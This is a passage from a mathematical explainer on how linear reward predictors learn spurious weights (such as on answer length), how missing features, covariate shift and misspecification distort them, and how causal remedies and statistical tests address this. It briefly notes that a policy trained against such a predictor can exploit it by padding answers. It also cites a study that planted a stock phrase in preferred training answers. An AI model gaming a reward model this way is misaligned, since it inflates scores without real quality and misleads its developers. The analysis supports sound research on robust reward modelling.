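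corr(p, r) = Var(p) / (sd(p) sd(r)) = sd(p)/sd(r) = √R²,

which is 0.48 here. (If p is constant, R² is zero and the correlation is undefined.) No other member of the span has a higher correlation with r. For any g in the span, the covariance with r equals the covariance with p, which is at most sd(g) sd(p).

The identity holds for the projection but not for linear predictors in general. Correlation ignores the level and scale of the predictions, so every upward-sloping line in the example has a correlation of 0.48 with the expected reward. One of these lines predicts 0, 1 and 2, and its mean squared error of 0.40 is higher than the error from always predicting the average.

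Noise lowers the correlation measured in practice because it adds variance to the rewards but not to the predictions. With the noise variance of 0.25 from above, the predictions have a correlation of 0.34 with individual ratings, but still 0.48 with expected reward.

A high R² doesn't show that the true relationship is nearly linear. Shalizi fitted straight lines to noisy values of a square-root function over three different sets of inputs and got R² values between 0.70 and 0.92. A single line fitted to all the data had an R² of 0.96, though he notes that it wasn't a good approximation anywhere.

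*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also defines a reasonable *proxy* (a reward function that stands in for the true one) by its correlation with the true reward, which must be positive over the situations and actions that a chosen base policy produces. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts the same definition. If the base policy generates the training data and expected reward is the true objective, any projection with R² above zero is a reasonable proxy. The three-response predictor meets this definition with a correlation of 0.48, even though it gives its highest score to responses that receive no reward.

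## What missing or badly measured features do to the learned reward

Two predictors trained on the same responses and ratings can assign very different weights to length if one has a feature the other lacks. For a fixed P, the effect of a missing feature follows from the fixed-point equation.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose the expected reward is a weighted sum of the predictor's features plus one feature it doesn't have:

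r(x) = β·φ(x) + γψ(x).

Here ψ is the missing feature and γ is its weight, while β holds the weights the other features would get if ψ were available. Then b = E_P[φr] = Aβ + γE_P[φψ], and multiplying by A⁻¹ gives the *omitted-variable formula*:

w* = β + γδ, where δ = A⁻¹E_P[φψ].

The list δ contains the least-squares weights that the delta rule would learn if the target were the missing feature instead of the reward. The predictor therefore replaces the missing feature with its least-squares estimate from the remaining features. If only one feature remains, and both features are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, δ is their correlation under P. If several remain, each feature's weight in δ reflects what it adds to the estimate once the others are taken into account.

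In the three-response example the expected reward is 2 × length − length², so the missing feature is length squared and γ is −1. The least-squares line for length squared is −0.21 + 1.63 × length. The learned weights are therefore 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 on the constant and 2 − 1.63 = 0.37 on length, the same as the fixed point found earlier.

If the missing feature is orthogonal to all the others, δ is zero and the learned weights equal β, but the predictions still lack the term γψ.

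### Quality, length and a noisy measurement

A feature can also be measured inaccurately. Suppose an answer's expected reward depends only on its quality. The predictor has only two features: an automatic checker's score, which equals quality plus an independent error, and the answer's length, which has a correlation of 0.6 with quality but no effect on the reward. Quality, length and the checker's error all have mean 0 and variance 1.

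The measured score has variance 2, because the error adds to the variance of quality, but its covariance with the reward is only 1. The fixed-point equations for its weight w_M and the weight on length w_L are

2w_M + 0.6w_L = 1

0.6w_M + w_L = 0.6,

and the solution is w_M = 0.39 and w_L = 0.37. The predictor gives length almost as much weight as measured quality, although the correct weights on true quality and length are 1 and 0.

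Unlike noise in the reward, noise in a feature moves the fixed point. It increases that feature's average square in A without increasing b, so it lowers the feature's weight, and correlated features take over part of the credit. If the correlation is ρ and the error has variance v, the weights are

w_M = (1 − ρ²)/(1 + v − ρ²) and w_L = ρv/(1 + v − ρ²).

The *reliability* of the measurement is the share of its variance that comes from true quality, 1/(1 + v). With ρ = 0.6, the weights are:

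| Reliability of measured quality | Weight on measured quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 0 (quality missing) | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The last row is the omitted-variable formula, with the full correlation of 0.6 going to length.

Whether the weight of 0.37 is a mistake depends on how the predictor is used. If all the variables are jointly normal, then among answers with the same measured quality, those that are one standard deviation longer have true quality 0.37 higher on average. Shalizi makes the general point that the best linear predictor based on noisy features is still the best one if the same noisy features will be available later. But padding a given answer by one standard deviation of length raises the prediction by 0.37 without raising the expected reward, and a policy trained against the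 predictor can exploit this.

Psychologists meet the same problem when they control for something they have measured badly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat increases both ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths. Controlling for recorded temperature removed the correlation between sales and deaths. Controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, the analysis wrongly found a separate link between sales and deaths 92% of the time. Larger samples make this error more frequent, because the leftover weight is nonzero under P and more data makes it easier to detect.

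Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives were most common at moderate reliability, which seems to conflict with the steady trend in the table. In *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) traced this peak to an assumption that both predictors are equally unreliable. They proved that when only the true cause is measured with error, the spurious partial correlation rises steadily as reliability falls. This result applies when length is the other predictor, since software can count characters exactly.

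Fokoué (2026) simulated nearly the same situation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*. A hidden variable, user engagement, increases both the quality and the length of an answer, and preference depends only on quality. Ordinary least squares on length and a noisy quality score gave length a weight of about 0.53.

Fokoué's remedy removes whatever length can predict from both the preference and the quality score, then regresses what remains of the preference on what remains of the quality score. The resulting reward model gives length a weight of about zero, which Fokoué presents as the correct causal estimate. In a linear model, however, this procedure gives the quality score exactly the weight it had in the ordinary regression, which would again be 0.39 in the example above. Length gets zero weight because the final formula leaves it out. That weight is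 correct in the simulation because Fokoué built the simulation that way, but the procedure would give the same zero if raters really liked long answers.

### Causal remedies for spurious weights

No method can tell from A and b alone whether a weight is spurious. A and b would be the same as in the example if raters instead responded to the checker's score with weight 0.39 and to length with weight 0.37, plus something unrelated to either. The delta rule would therefore reach the same fixed point, but removing the weight on length, which corrects the predictor in the example, would damage it here. Every remedy therefore needs some information or assumption beyond these averages.

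The simplest remedy is a length penalty. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses one as a baseline, subtracting 0.001 points of reward per character. A fixed penalty is correct only if it matches the spurious weight on length. The paper's method instead adjusts selected neurons in a trained reward model while it scores an answer, and covers five types of bias. Someone must still name the biases in advance, because the method finds the neurons by comparing their activity with each spurious feature on 500 examples.

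Removing the weight on length also makes predictions less accurate under P. In the example, the mean squared error is 0.39 with both features. It rises to 0.52 if a penalty cancels the weight on length and leaves the weight on measured quality unchanged. A predictor fitted without length puts a weight of 0.50 on measured quality and has an error of 0.50.

Another approach adds training examples in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Crome, a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues' *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), does this for reward models trained on comparisons. A language model lists the attributes that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. Crome also matches two existing answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so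 differences in length or style shouldn't affect the score.

On RewardBench, a Crome model based on Gemma-2-9B reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. It also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change that leave an answer's meaning intact, such as paraphrasing. But on difficult chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons across base models and training methods.

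Crome doesn't need a list of spurious features, but it relies on the language model's list of relevant ones. Its theoretical guarantee also assumes that spurious features are not effects of the relevant ones. Length often breaks this assumption, since adding a missing fact makes an answer longer. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge such effects and designed the unrelated-question pairs partly to deal with them.

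A third approach changes the features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a network's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part. A linear reward head takes only the causal part as input, and a penalty limits the information that part can carry. A second head is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal part, while training also changes the features to make those predictions fail.

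To test the method, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and the new model's by 1.7. On unmodified data, the new model was more accurate than the standard one on average, but slightly less accurate on three benchmarks, MATH, ASDiv and SHP.

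It isn't obvious why this works, because the method pushes anything that predicts preference out of the non-causal part, and the phrase did predict preference in the modified training data. The limit on information may account for most of the benefit, since InfoRM, an earlier method that has such a limit but doesn't split the features, lost only 4.0 points.

Yang and colleagues also report that the new model's average score hardly changes with the length of the answer. They measured this only on preferred solutions to mathematics problems, whose quality should vary little. It would be a poor test over all answers, because if quality correlates with length, even a perfect predictor's scores will too. A better test is to change an answer's length while keeping its quality fixed.

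### Missing interactions and negative patterning

A predictor can measure every relevant property exactly and still lack a feature for how they combine. Psychologists study this with *negative patterning*, in which food follows a tone alone or a light alone, but not the two together.

Suppose the only features are the presence of cue A and the presence of cue B, with no constant, and the three kinds of trial are equally common. By symmetry both cues get the same weight w. Cue A appears in two thirds of trials, both cues appear together in one third, and A appears with a reward in one third. The fixed-point equation is

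(2/3)w + (1/3)w = 1/3,

so w = 1/3. The predictions are 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 2/3 for both together. The predictor gives its highest score to the only combination that earns nothing.

Adding a constant feature solves this version of the task. With a weight of 2 on the constant and −1 on each cue, the predictions are 1 for either cue alone and 0 for both together. But if trials with neither cue and no food are added and are as common as the other three kinds, the best weights are 0.5 on the constant and 0 on each cue, and all four predictions are 0.5. Swapping the food and no-food outcomes in this four-trial task gives the logic function that a single Adaline cannot realise.

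*The arguments of associations* (Harris, 2010) describes a theory in which the cues share an element that is equally active whether one cue or both are present. This element gets the same weight of 2, and because it is inactive when both cues are absent, it also solves the four-case task. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* (Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that assumptions about input features strongly limited the scope of earlier delta-rule models.

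Animals can learn negative patterning, usually slowly. In *When is the Rat Retrosplenial Cortex Required for Stimulus Integration?* (Nelson, Hindley and colleagues, 2018), rats trained for 24 sessions learned to press a lever for food during either a tone or flashing lights, and to press less when both came together. They could have done this by counting cues, so the researchers trained a third cue and tested it in new pairs. The results indicated that the rats had learned about the specific combination. *Bimodal Patterning Discrimination in Harnessed Honey Bees* (Mansur, Rodrigues and Mota, 2018) found that bees can learn negative patterning with a visual cue and an odour.

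Fruit flies initially make the additive predictor's mistake. Durrieu, Wystrach and colleagues (2020), in *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations*, gave flies electric shocks with each of two odours but not with their mixture. After one training cycle, the flies avoided the safe mixture more than the shocked odours. After five cycles, they preferred the mixture to the shocked odours but still avoided it when the alternative was a new odour. With a second pair of odours, flies showed no preference after one cycle but solved the task after five.

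### Configural cues and Pearce's model

One solution is to add a *configural cue*, a feature that is 1 only when A and B occur together. Kenneth Spence proposed this in 1952, and Harris credits Rescorla, and Whitlow and Wagner, with adding it to the Rescorla–Wagner model in the early 1970s. With weights of 1 on A, 1 on B and −2 on the configural cue, the predictions are exactly right.

The delta rule with a configural cue also makes the flies' initial mistake. At α = 0.1, starting from zero, the mean prediction is higher for the pair than for a single cue over roughly the first 34 trials. The predictions for the pair and a single cue are about 0.44 and 0.35 after 23 trials, and about 0.24 and 0.68 after 100 trials. Rewards on single-cue trials raise both cue weights quickly, and the configural cue takes longer to cancel their sum.

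The drawback of giving each combination of cues its own feature is the number of features required. Ten cues have 45 possible pairs and 1,023 possible combinations of any size, and each combination needs its own examples.

John Pearce's model gives every pattern of cues its own unit, which similar patterns partly activate. Melchers works out the model's long-run predictions in *Asymptotic Predictions of the Pearce-Model for Negative Patterning*. The similarity of two patterns is the fraction of the first pattern's cues that appear in the second, multiplied by the fraction of the second's cues that appear in the first. The similarity of cue A alone and the pair AB is therefore 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. If a reward counts as 1, the units for A and B settle at 2 and the unit for AB at −2. The prediction for A is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and for AB it is −2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. Similarities to stored patterns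 serve as the features here, and there are enough of them to fit A, B and AB. Pearce's learning rule isn't quite the delta rule, however, because only the current pattern's own unit changes on each trial.

Experiments on extinction provide some evidence for these models. Suppose A and B have each come to predict an outcome fully, and then appear together without it until the prediction for the pair is zero. In the original Rescorla–Wagner model, A alone then predicts 0. If a configural cue is added that learns at the same rate, it absorbs part of the change and A alone still predicts 1/3. In Pearce's model, A alone predicts 1/2. *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* (Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier, 2025) tested 207 students in a game about an imaginary creature's reactions to food. Responses recovered more after extinction with paired cues than after extinction with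 single cues. Both configural models fitted the data better than the original, and Pearce's fitted best.

Neither Pearce's model nor the delta rule with configural cues explains all the animal results. In the *biconditional* task, AB and CD bring food but AC and BD do not. Every cue appears equally often with and without food, so an additive predictor gives 0.5 for all four pairs. Adding a constant doesn't help because every pair contains two cues. Harris, Livesey and colleagues (2008), in *Negative patterning is easier than a biconditional discrimination*, found that rats learned this task less well than negative patterning. At equal learning rates and trial frequencies, both models learn the biconditional task faster. Shared elements could explain the rats' difficulty, since these elements help with negative patterning but not with the biconditional task.

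### Unobserved context

Sometimes the missing information is about the person or the situation. Suppose 70% of users are beginners who give long answers a reward of 1 and short answers 0, and the other 30% are experts who do the opposite. A predictor with no feature that distinguishes beginners from experts will converge to 0.7 for long answers and 0.3 for short ones if the mix of users is the same for both answer lengths. These are the correct averages, but they don't match any single user's rewards.

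The predictor needs a feature for the combination of user type and length, just as it needs a configural cue in negative patterning. A feature that records only whether the user is a beginner gets no weight in this example, because beginners and other users have the same average reward when short and long answers are equally common.

If the input x doesn't include user type, disagreement between beginners and experts counts as noise in R. Comparing several ratings of the same answer would then make this part of the error look irreducible, even though a record of who gave each rating could explain it.

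Shalizi points out that an unobserved variable can change the best weights without changing the distribution of the features. In his example, the outcome is X + Z plus noise, both variables have variance 1, and the predictor uses only X. The omitted-variable formula gives X a weight of 1.1 if the correlation between X and Z is 0.1, and 0.9 if it is −0.1. The distribution of X and the effect of X on the outcome are the same in both cases.

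### When adding a feature helps

Under P, adding a feature never increases the mean squared error of the projection, because the old predictor is still available with a weight of 0 on the new feature. To calculate the improvement, let u be the part of the new feature that the old ones can't predict, and let e be the old residual. The error falls by

(E_P[eu])² / E_P[u²].

In the quality example, adding length to measured quality reduces the error from 0.50 to 0.39.

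On other inputs, using length can make predictions worse. If quality and length keep their variances but are no longer correlated, the predictor that uses length, with its weights unchanged, has an error of 0.66, while the one that uses only measured quality still has an error of 0.50. If the correlation reverses to −0.6, the error with length rises to 0.93. Using length reduces the error only when the correlation is above about 0.35.

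Fokoué's simulations show larger effects. In one, a classifier can use both shape, which determines the label but predicts it with only about 85% accuracy, and colour, which agrees with the label in 98% of training examples. This classifier reaches nearly 99% accuracy in training but falls to 14% on test data where the link between colour and label is reversed. A classifier that uses only shape stays near 85%.

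In another, reversing the sign of a spurious feature increases the standard predictor's error about 18-fold. The same change increases a "causally adjusted" predictor's error by only 6%, but that predictor is also given the hidden variable that causes the spurious correlation. The comparison therefore shows the value of measuring a missing cause, which is not always possible.

Even adding a feature that really does affect reward can distort the weight on another feature. Suppose reward is accuracy minus padding. Accuracy and padding are uncorrelated with each other, but each has a correlation of 0.3 with length, and all three have variance 1. With length as the only feature, the effects of accuracy and padding cancel, and length correctly gets a weight of 0. Adding accuracy leaves only the effect of padding omitted, so the weight on length becomes −0.33. The error under P falls, but the predictor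 now penalises length. If padding is added as well, the expected reward is a linear combination of the features, and the weight on length returns to 0.

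## How the mix of training inputs changes the learned reward

The weight on length can change even when the features and raters stay the same, if the mix of responses changes. A developer might collect ratings on new prompts or switch to a chatbot that writes longer answers. Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when the frequencies of the inputs change but the expected reward of each input does not. Let Q be the new distribution, let w_P and w_Q be the delta rule's fixed points under the old and new distributions, and let A_P and A_Q be the corresponding matrices of average feature products.

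### When the mix makes no difference

If the problem is realisable, some weights β satisfy r(x) = β·φ(x) for every input. Then E_P[φr] = A_Pβ, so whenever A_P has an inverse, the fixed point is A_P⁻¹A_Pβ = β, which does not depend on P. P still affects how quickly the weights approach β and how much noise disturbs them during training.

With a constant and length as the features, A_P is invertible if training includes at least two different lengths, which the medium-only case does not. If short, medium and long responses earned 0, 1 and 2, training would eventually produce the correct weights of 0 and 1, even with only one long response for every million short ones.

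### The shift formula

If the problem is misspecified, the predictor leaves a residual e_P under the old distribution, so r(x) = w_P·φ(x) + e_P(x). Multiplying by the features and averaging over Q gives

E_Q[φr] = A_Qw_P + E_Q[φe_P].

Multiplying by A_Q⁻¹ turns the left side into w_Q, and therefore

w_Q − w_P = A_Q⁻¹E_Q[φe_P].

The residual e_P is orthogonal to every feature under P, so E_P[φe_P] is zero, but E_Q[φe_P] generally isn't. The formula has the same form as the omitted-variable formula, with e_P as the missing feature.

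Suppose Q consists of P plus extra copies of one input x, and these copies make up a share t of Q. The weights shift by t e_P(x) A_Q⁻¹φ(x). If the predictor is already right about x on average, the extra copies don't change the weights. Otherwise, they reduce the error on x but may increase it on other inputs. In the three-response example, adding ten long responses to 1,000 training examples lowers the slope on length from 0.37 to 0.34. Adding ten short or ten medium ones raises it by only about 0.003.

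By the same calculation, some change in the mix moves the weights in every misspecified problem. If no extra input moved them, φ(x)e_P(x) would be zero for every x. With a constant feature, the residual would then be zero everywhere, and the problem would be realisable. Buja and colleagues state the general result for least squares, that the weights depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true mean is nonlinear in the features. Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, accordingly define two best linear models for the same true function, one for the training inputs and one for the target inputs, and reweight the training data to estimate the second.

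### The three-response example under other mixes

The original shares correspond to 450 short, 450 medium and 100 long responses out of 1,000. Suppose a developer adds 350 long responses, and later removes 350 short ones. The expected rewards stay the same. The fixed points are:

| Short, medium, long | Weight on constant | Weight on length | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450, 450, 100 | 0.21 | +0.37 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.95 |
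| 450, 450, 450 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 100, 450, 450 | 0.95 | −0.37 | 0.95, 0.58, 0.21 |

The second row follows from the first by the shift formula. Under equal shares, the old residuals of −0.21, 0.42 and −0.95 average −0.25, and their products with length average −0.49. Multiplying these two averages by A_Q⁻¹ gives shifts of +0.12 in the weight on the constant and −0.37 in the weight on length.

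If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of short, medium and long responses, the slope is

p₁(p₀ − p₂) / (p₀p₁ + p₁p₂ + 4p₀p₂).

The sign of the line's slope depends only on whether short or long responses are more common. The line mostly follows the rise in reward from short to medium responses when long ones are rare, and the fall from medium to long when short ones are rare. Three developers with these three datasets could report that raters like long answers, don't care about length, or like short answers, even if the same raters scored all the responses by the same standard.

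Berk and colleagues describe how this can mislead an analyst who compares groups. Suppose income depends on education in the same nonlinear way for men and women, but the two groups have different levels of education. Straight lines fitted to each group will have different slopes, and the analyst may conclude that education affects income differently for men and women. Similarly, if one group of users mostly sees short answers and another mostly sees long ones, an analyst who fits each group separately could wrongly conclude that they have opposite tastes.

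Comparing two groups' average ratings at the same length shows whether the groups have different tastes or only see different answers. If they differ only in what they see, their averages match at each length. The beginners and experts in the earlier example had opposite tastes, so their average ratings of long answers differed.

With one feature, it is easy to see that two datasets have different mixes. Buja and colleagues warn that with even a moderate number of features, the effect of the mix can be almost impossible to diagnose if studies summarise each feature separately. Suppose an answer earns 1 if it is both accurate and on topic, and 0 otherwise, and the features are a constant and an indicator for each property. In two datasets, half the answers are accurate and half are on topic, but 25% have both properties in the first dataset and 40% in the second. The predicted reward for an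 answer with both is 0.75 in the first and 0.90 in the second. The separate summaries of each feature are the same in both datasets, so they can't be used to explain the difference.

### How far the weights can move

The weights stay within a bounded region however the mix changes. With d features, any d inputs with linearly independent feature lists have exactly one set of weights that predicts all their rewards correctly. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* uses a lemma from Forsgren (1996), which shows that every weighted least-squares fit is a weighted average of these exact fits. The fixed point therefore lies in their *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains them.

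The lemma also gives the proportions of the average. Each exact fit counts in proportion to the product of its inputs' shares, multiplied by the squared determinant of their feature matrix. In the three-response example, each pair of lengths determines one line:

| Exact fit through | Constant, slope | Proportional to | Share under the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 0, 1 | p₀p₁ | 47% |
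| Medium and long | 2, −1 | p₁p₂ | 11% |
| Short and long | 0, 0 | 4p₀p₂ | 42% |

The average slope is 0.47 − 0.11, which comes to 0.37 using the unrounded values, as before. The factor of 4 is the squared difference in length between short and long responses. In general, when the features are a constant and one other number, the slope is an average of the slopes between all pairs of inputs, with more weight on pairs that are further apart.

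The hull here is a triangle with corners at (0, 1), (2, −1) and (0, 0), so the slope can range from −1 to 1 and the prediction for long responses from 0 to 2. Training on only two of the lengths gives a corner. Mixes of all three lengths give the points inside the triangle, with exactly one mix for each point, so any change in the shares of the three lengths moves the line.

Rare inputs can strongly affect the learned reward. If 99% of responses are medium, the prediction for them is close to the correct value of 1, but the slope depends on the remaining 1%. With 0.9% short and 0.1% long responses, the prediction for long ones is 1.79. Swapping those two shares lowers it to 0.20. A developer who checked only the average error would see almost no difference between the two predictors, because both are nearly perfect on 99% of the data.

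In other problems, every weight in the hull has the same sign. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* gives an example with two actions whose rewards are 20 and 3. The predictor has no constant term and only one feature, which is 3 for the first action and 1 for the second. A weight of 20/3 (about 6.7) fits the first action exactly and a weight of 3 fits the second, so every mix gives a weight between these values. Equal shares give 6.3, which is close to the first action's weight because that action's squared feature is nine times as large. The weight is positive under every mix, so the predictor always ranks the better action first, although it can't get both rewards right. The paper generalises this into a condition under which misspecification never changes the predictor's top choice.

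For larger problems, the hull is more useful for understanding than for calculation, because 100 inputs and 20 features can give about 5 × 10²⁰ exact fits. Some of these fits may be extreme. For example, if 100-word answers earn 0.5 on average and 101-word answers earn 0.6, the line through the two predicts 10.5 for a 200-word answer. But least squares gives a pair of answers one word apart only a ten-thousandth of the weight of an equally common pair 100 words apart. Such a line therefore has much influence only if almost all the training answers have nearly the same length.

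### Misspecification as dependence on the mix

When a regression model is misspecified, the distribution of the inputs helps determine the least-squares weights. In the three-response example, the weight on length is undefined until someone specifies how common each length is. Classical regression theory usually treats the inputs as fixed, even if they are a random sample, because their distribution is *ancillary*, meaning that it carries no information about the weights. Buja and colleagues point out that this argument assumes the model is correct.

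Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) use this dependence to define well-specification in *Models as Approximations — Part II*. A quantity, such as a slope, is well-specified for a given relationship between inputs and outcomes if it has the same value under every acceptable distribution of inputs. Distributions that leave the quantity undetermined, such as one with only medium responses, are not acceptable.

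This definition doesn't assume that a linear model is true, and it applies to quantities other than weights. For example, the average reward is well-specified only if every input has the same expected reward. In the three-response example, the average reward is not well-specified, because it changes from 0.45 under the original mix to 0.33 under equal shares.

The fitting method can also make a quantity misspecified. With weight decay of strength c, the fixed point for a realisable reward is (A_P + cI)⁻¹A_Pβ, which still depends on P. If short, medium and long responses earn 0, 1 and 2, and c is 0.1, the slope settles at 0.82 under the original mix and at 0.86 if the shares of short and long responses are swapped. The mix of inputs can therefore matter a little even when the features are adequate. Buja and colleagues identify an exception, a penalty proportional to A_P, which shrinks all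 the weights by the same factor under every mix.

Buja and colleagues also reject the idea of "omitted variable bias" in regressions that only describe associations. In their view, the weight on length in a predictor that includes quality as a feature and the weight in one that doesn't are different quantities, and neither is the true one. By the same reasoning, the slopes of +0.37 and −0.37 each correctly describe the best line for their own training mix.

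That seems right if the goal is to predict rewards for the same mix of responses. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to know what happens when a chatbot lengthens its answers, a causal question that Buja and colleagues explicitly set aside. If length itself causes the rewards in the example, then under every mix, going from short to medium gains 1 and going from medium to long loses 1, and none of the three fitted slopes captures both changes.

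Economists face a related problem when a model implies more equations than it has unknowns. If the model is wrong, different ways of combining the equations give different answers, even with unlimited data. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, reviewed recent applications of such models in the *American Economic Review*. They found little formal testing of whether the models were correct, and widespread use of estimators that would be inefficient if the models were correct. They interpret this as broad acceptance that different estimators estimate different quantities when the model is wrong.

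### Comparing weighted and unweighted fits

If the expected reward is linear in the features, fits that weight the same examples differently should differ only because of noise. In 1980 and 1981, Halbert White used this fact to test for misspecification, adapting a more general test by Jerry Hausman. *Additional Topics on Linear Regression*, a set of lecture notes, explains the procedure. The analyst fits the model once with every example counted equally and once with example weights that depend only on the inputs. If D is the difference between the two sets of fitted weights and n is the number of examples, the test statistic is

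n DᵀV⁻¹D,

where V is an estimate of the covariance matrix of √n D. When the linear model is correct and n is large, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. An unusually large value is therefore evidence of misspecification.

White suggested giving the most weight to examples in regions where the linear fit is poor. The analyst regresses the squared training errors on the features, their squares and their cross-products, and uses the predictions as weights. In the three-response example with a noise variance of 0.25, a long response counts almost four times as much as a short one, and the slope falls from 0.37 to 0.03. If the weights instead make the three lengths count equally, the slope falls to 0. With 100 examples, the standard error of that change is only about 0.06, so the test would almost certainly detect the problem.

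Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2013), in *What Are We Weighting For?*, compare weighted and unweighted fits on the first wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that deliberately oversampled low-income households. They estimate the difference in log earnings between black and white male household heads with the same schooling and potential experience. The estimate is −0.344 with every man counted equally and −0.260 with weights that undo the oversampling. Black men therefore earned an estimated 71% as much as comparable white men in the unweighted fit and 77% in the weighted fit.

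This difference doesn't prove that the regression was nonlinear. Solon and colleagues note that weighted and unweighted fits can also differ if the chance of entering the sample depends on the outcome, and the survey did select partly on income. A reward predictor has the same problem if users mostly leave ratings when they are annoyed. The average recorded reward for each input is then too low, by an amount that varies between inputs. This selection could make the test fail even if the true expected reward is linear.

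Buja and colleagues prefer examining how a coefficient varies across the data to a yes-or-no test for misspecification, because they expect nearly every model to be misspecified to some degree. Their diagnostic refits the regression several times, each time giving more weight to examples near a different value of one feature. When they modelled the number of homeless people in the Los Angeles census tracts, the coefficient on the percentage of minority residents was negative when the fit emphasised tracts with few minority residents and positive when it emphasised tracts with many. A single regression would not show this change of sign.

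A passed test is weak evidence that the model is correct, because some reweightings of the examples don't change the fit even when the model is badly misspecified. Suppose responses of length 0, 1, 2 and 3 have expected rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0. If all four lengths are equally common, the least-squares line is flat at 0.5, and every prediction is wrong by 0.5. Reweighting the lengths to shares of 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 gives the same line, so a test comparing the two fits has no power to detect the misspecification, even with unlimited data.

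*Additional Topics on Linear Regression* describes tests by Bierens and by Zheng that avoid this weakness and can detect any nonlinearity in the training data, given enough examples. Zheng's test in effect multiplies each prediction error by the average error on inputs with similar features. Independent noise averages out of these products, but the squared residual remains and makes their average positive.

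Even these tests can't detect errors on inputs that never occur in training. If the training data in the three-response example contain only short and medium responses, every reweighting gives the same line, which fits them perfectly but is wrong by 2 on long responses. Buja and colleagues note more generally that a curved relationship can look straight over a narrow range of inputs.

Tests that use only the measured features can also miss a change in something the features don't record. In the earlier example with measured quality and length, if all the variables are jointly normal, the average reward given the two features is exactly linear. Reweighting examples by those features would leave the learned weights at 0.39 and 0.37, so the predictor would pass the test. But those weights would be wrong if a chatbot began to pad its answers.

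## How large the error can be on other inputs, and what choosing or reweighting data can fix

If a developer keeps the weights learned under P and uses the predictor on inputs from Q, the error on each input stays the same, but the average error can change because some inputs become more common and others rarer.

### The density-ratio bound

Let C be the largest value of Q(x)/P(x) over all inputs. Squared errors can't be negative, so for any predictor f,

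E_Q[(r − f)²] = Σ Q(x)(r(x) − f(x))² ≤ C Σ P(x)(r(x) − f(x))² = C E_P[(r − f)²].

Mean squared error therefore grows by at most a factor of C. If short and long responses swap shares in the three-response example, Q is (0.10, 0.45, 0.45), C is 4.5 and the bound is 0.85. The actual error rises from 0.19 to 0.49. It would reach the bound only if all of the original error fell on long responses, the only ones that become 4.5 times as common, but slightly more than half of it falls on short and medium ones.

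The bound is weak for rare inputs. If Q contains only the input x, then C is 1/P(x), and the error at x can be as large as √(E_P[e²]/P(x)). For long responses this bound is 1.38, compared with an actual error of 0.95. For an input that makes up one millionth of the training data, the bound would be 435. If x never occurs in training, C is infinite and there is no bound.

### The worst single input

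The error on an unseen input could be anything unless we assume something about the reward there. The usual assumption is that some function g in the feature span is within ε of the expected reward on every input, including those that never occur in training. In the example, the flat line at 0.5 satisfies this with ε = 0.5, and no other line achieves a smaller ε.

Least squares need not find g, because it minimises the average squared error under P, not the largest error. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, use the term *approximation factor* for a method's error divided by the smallest error that any member of the span achieves. Least squares has a factor of 1 for the average squared error under P and, in the example, a factor of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for the largest error.

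To bound this factor in general, let Δ = r − g, which is never larger than ε in absolute value. Projection leaves g unchanged because g is already in the span, so p − g is the projection of Δ:

p(x) − g(x) = Σ_z P(z) k(x, z) Δ(z), where k(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(z).

The absolute value of this sum is at most ε times the average of |k(x, z)| over z. An average of absolute values never exceeds the square root of the average square. Because the average of φ(z)φ(z)ᵀ is A, the average square is

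φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹AA⁻¹φ(x) = φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x) = h(x).

So p(x) is within ε√h(x) of g(x), and g(x) is within ε of r(x). Adding the two gives

|r(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε(1 + √h(x)).

Statisticians call h(x), up to a factor of the sample size, the *leverage* of x. It is large when the features of x are unlike those common in training. In the example, it is 1.99 for short responses, 1.29 for medium ones and 5.26 for long ones, so the error on long responses is at most 1.65. The error due to noise in a linear regression's prediction at a new input also grows with √h(x), and it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, a standard result that Li and Jiang (2026) recall in *Q-MMR*.

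Unlike the density ratio, leverage can be finite for an input that never occurs in training. If half the training responses are short and half are medium, a long response has leverage 10. The predictor's error on that response is at most 2.08, and the actual error is 2.

### Choosing the training inputs

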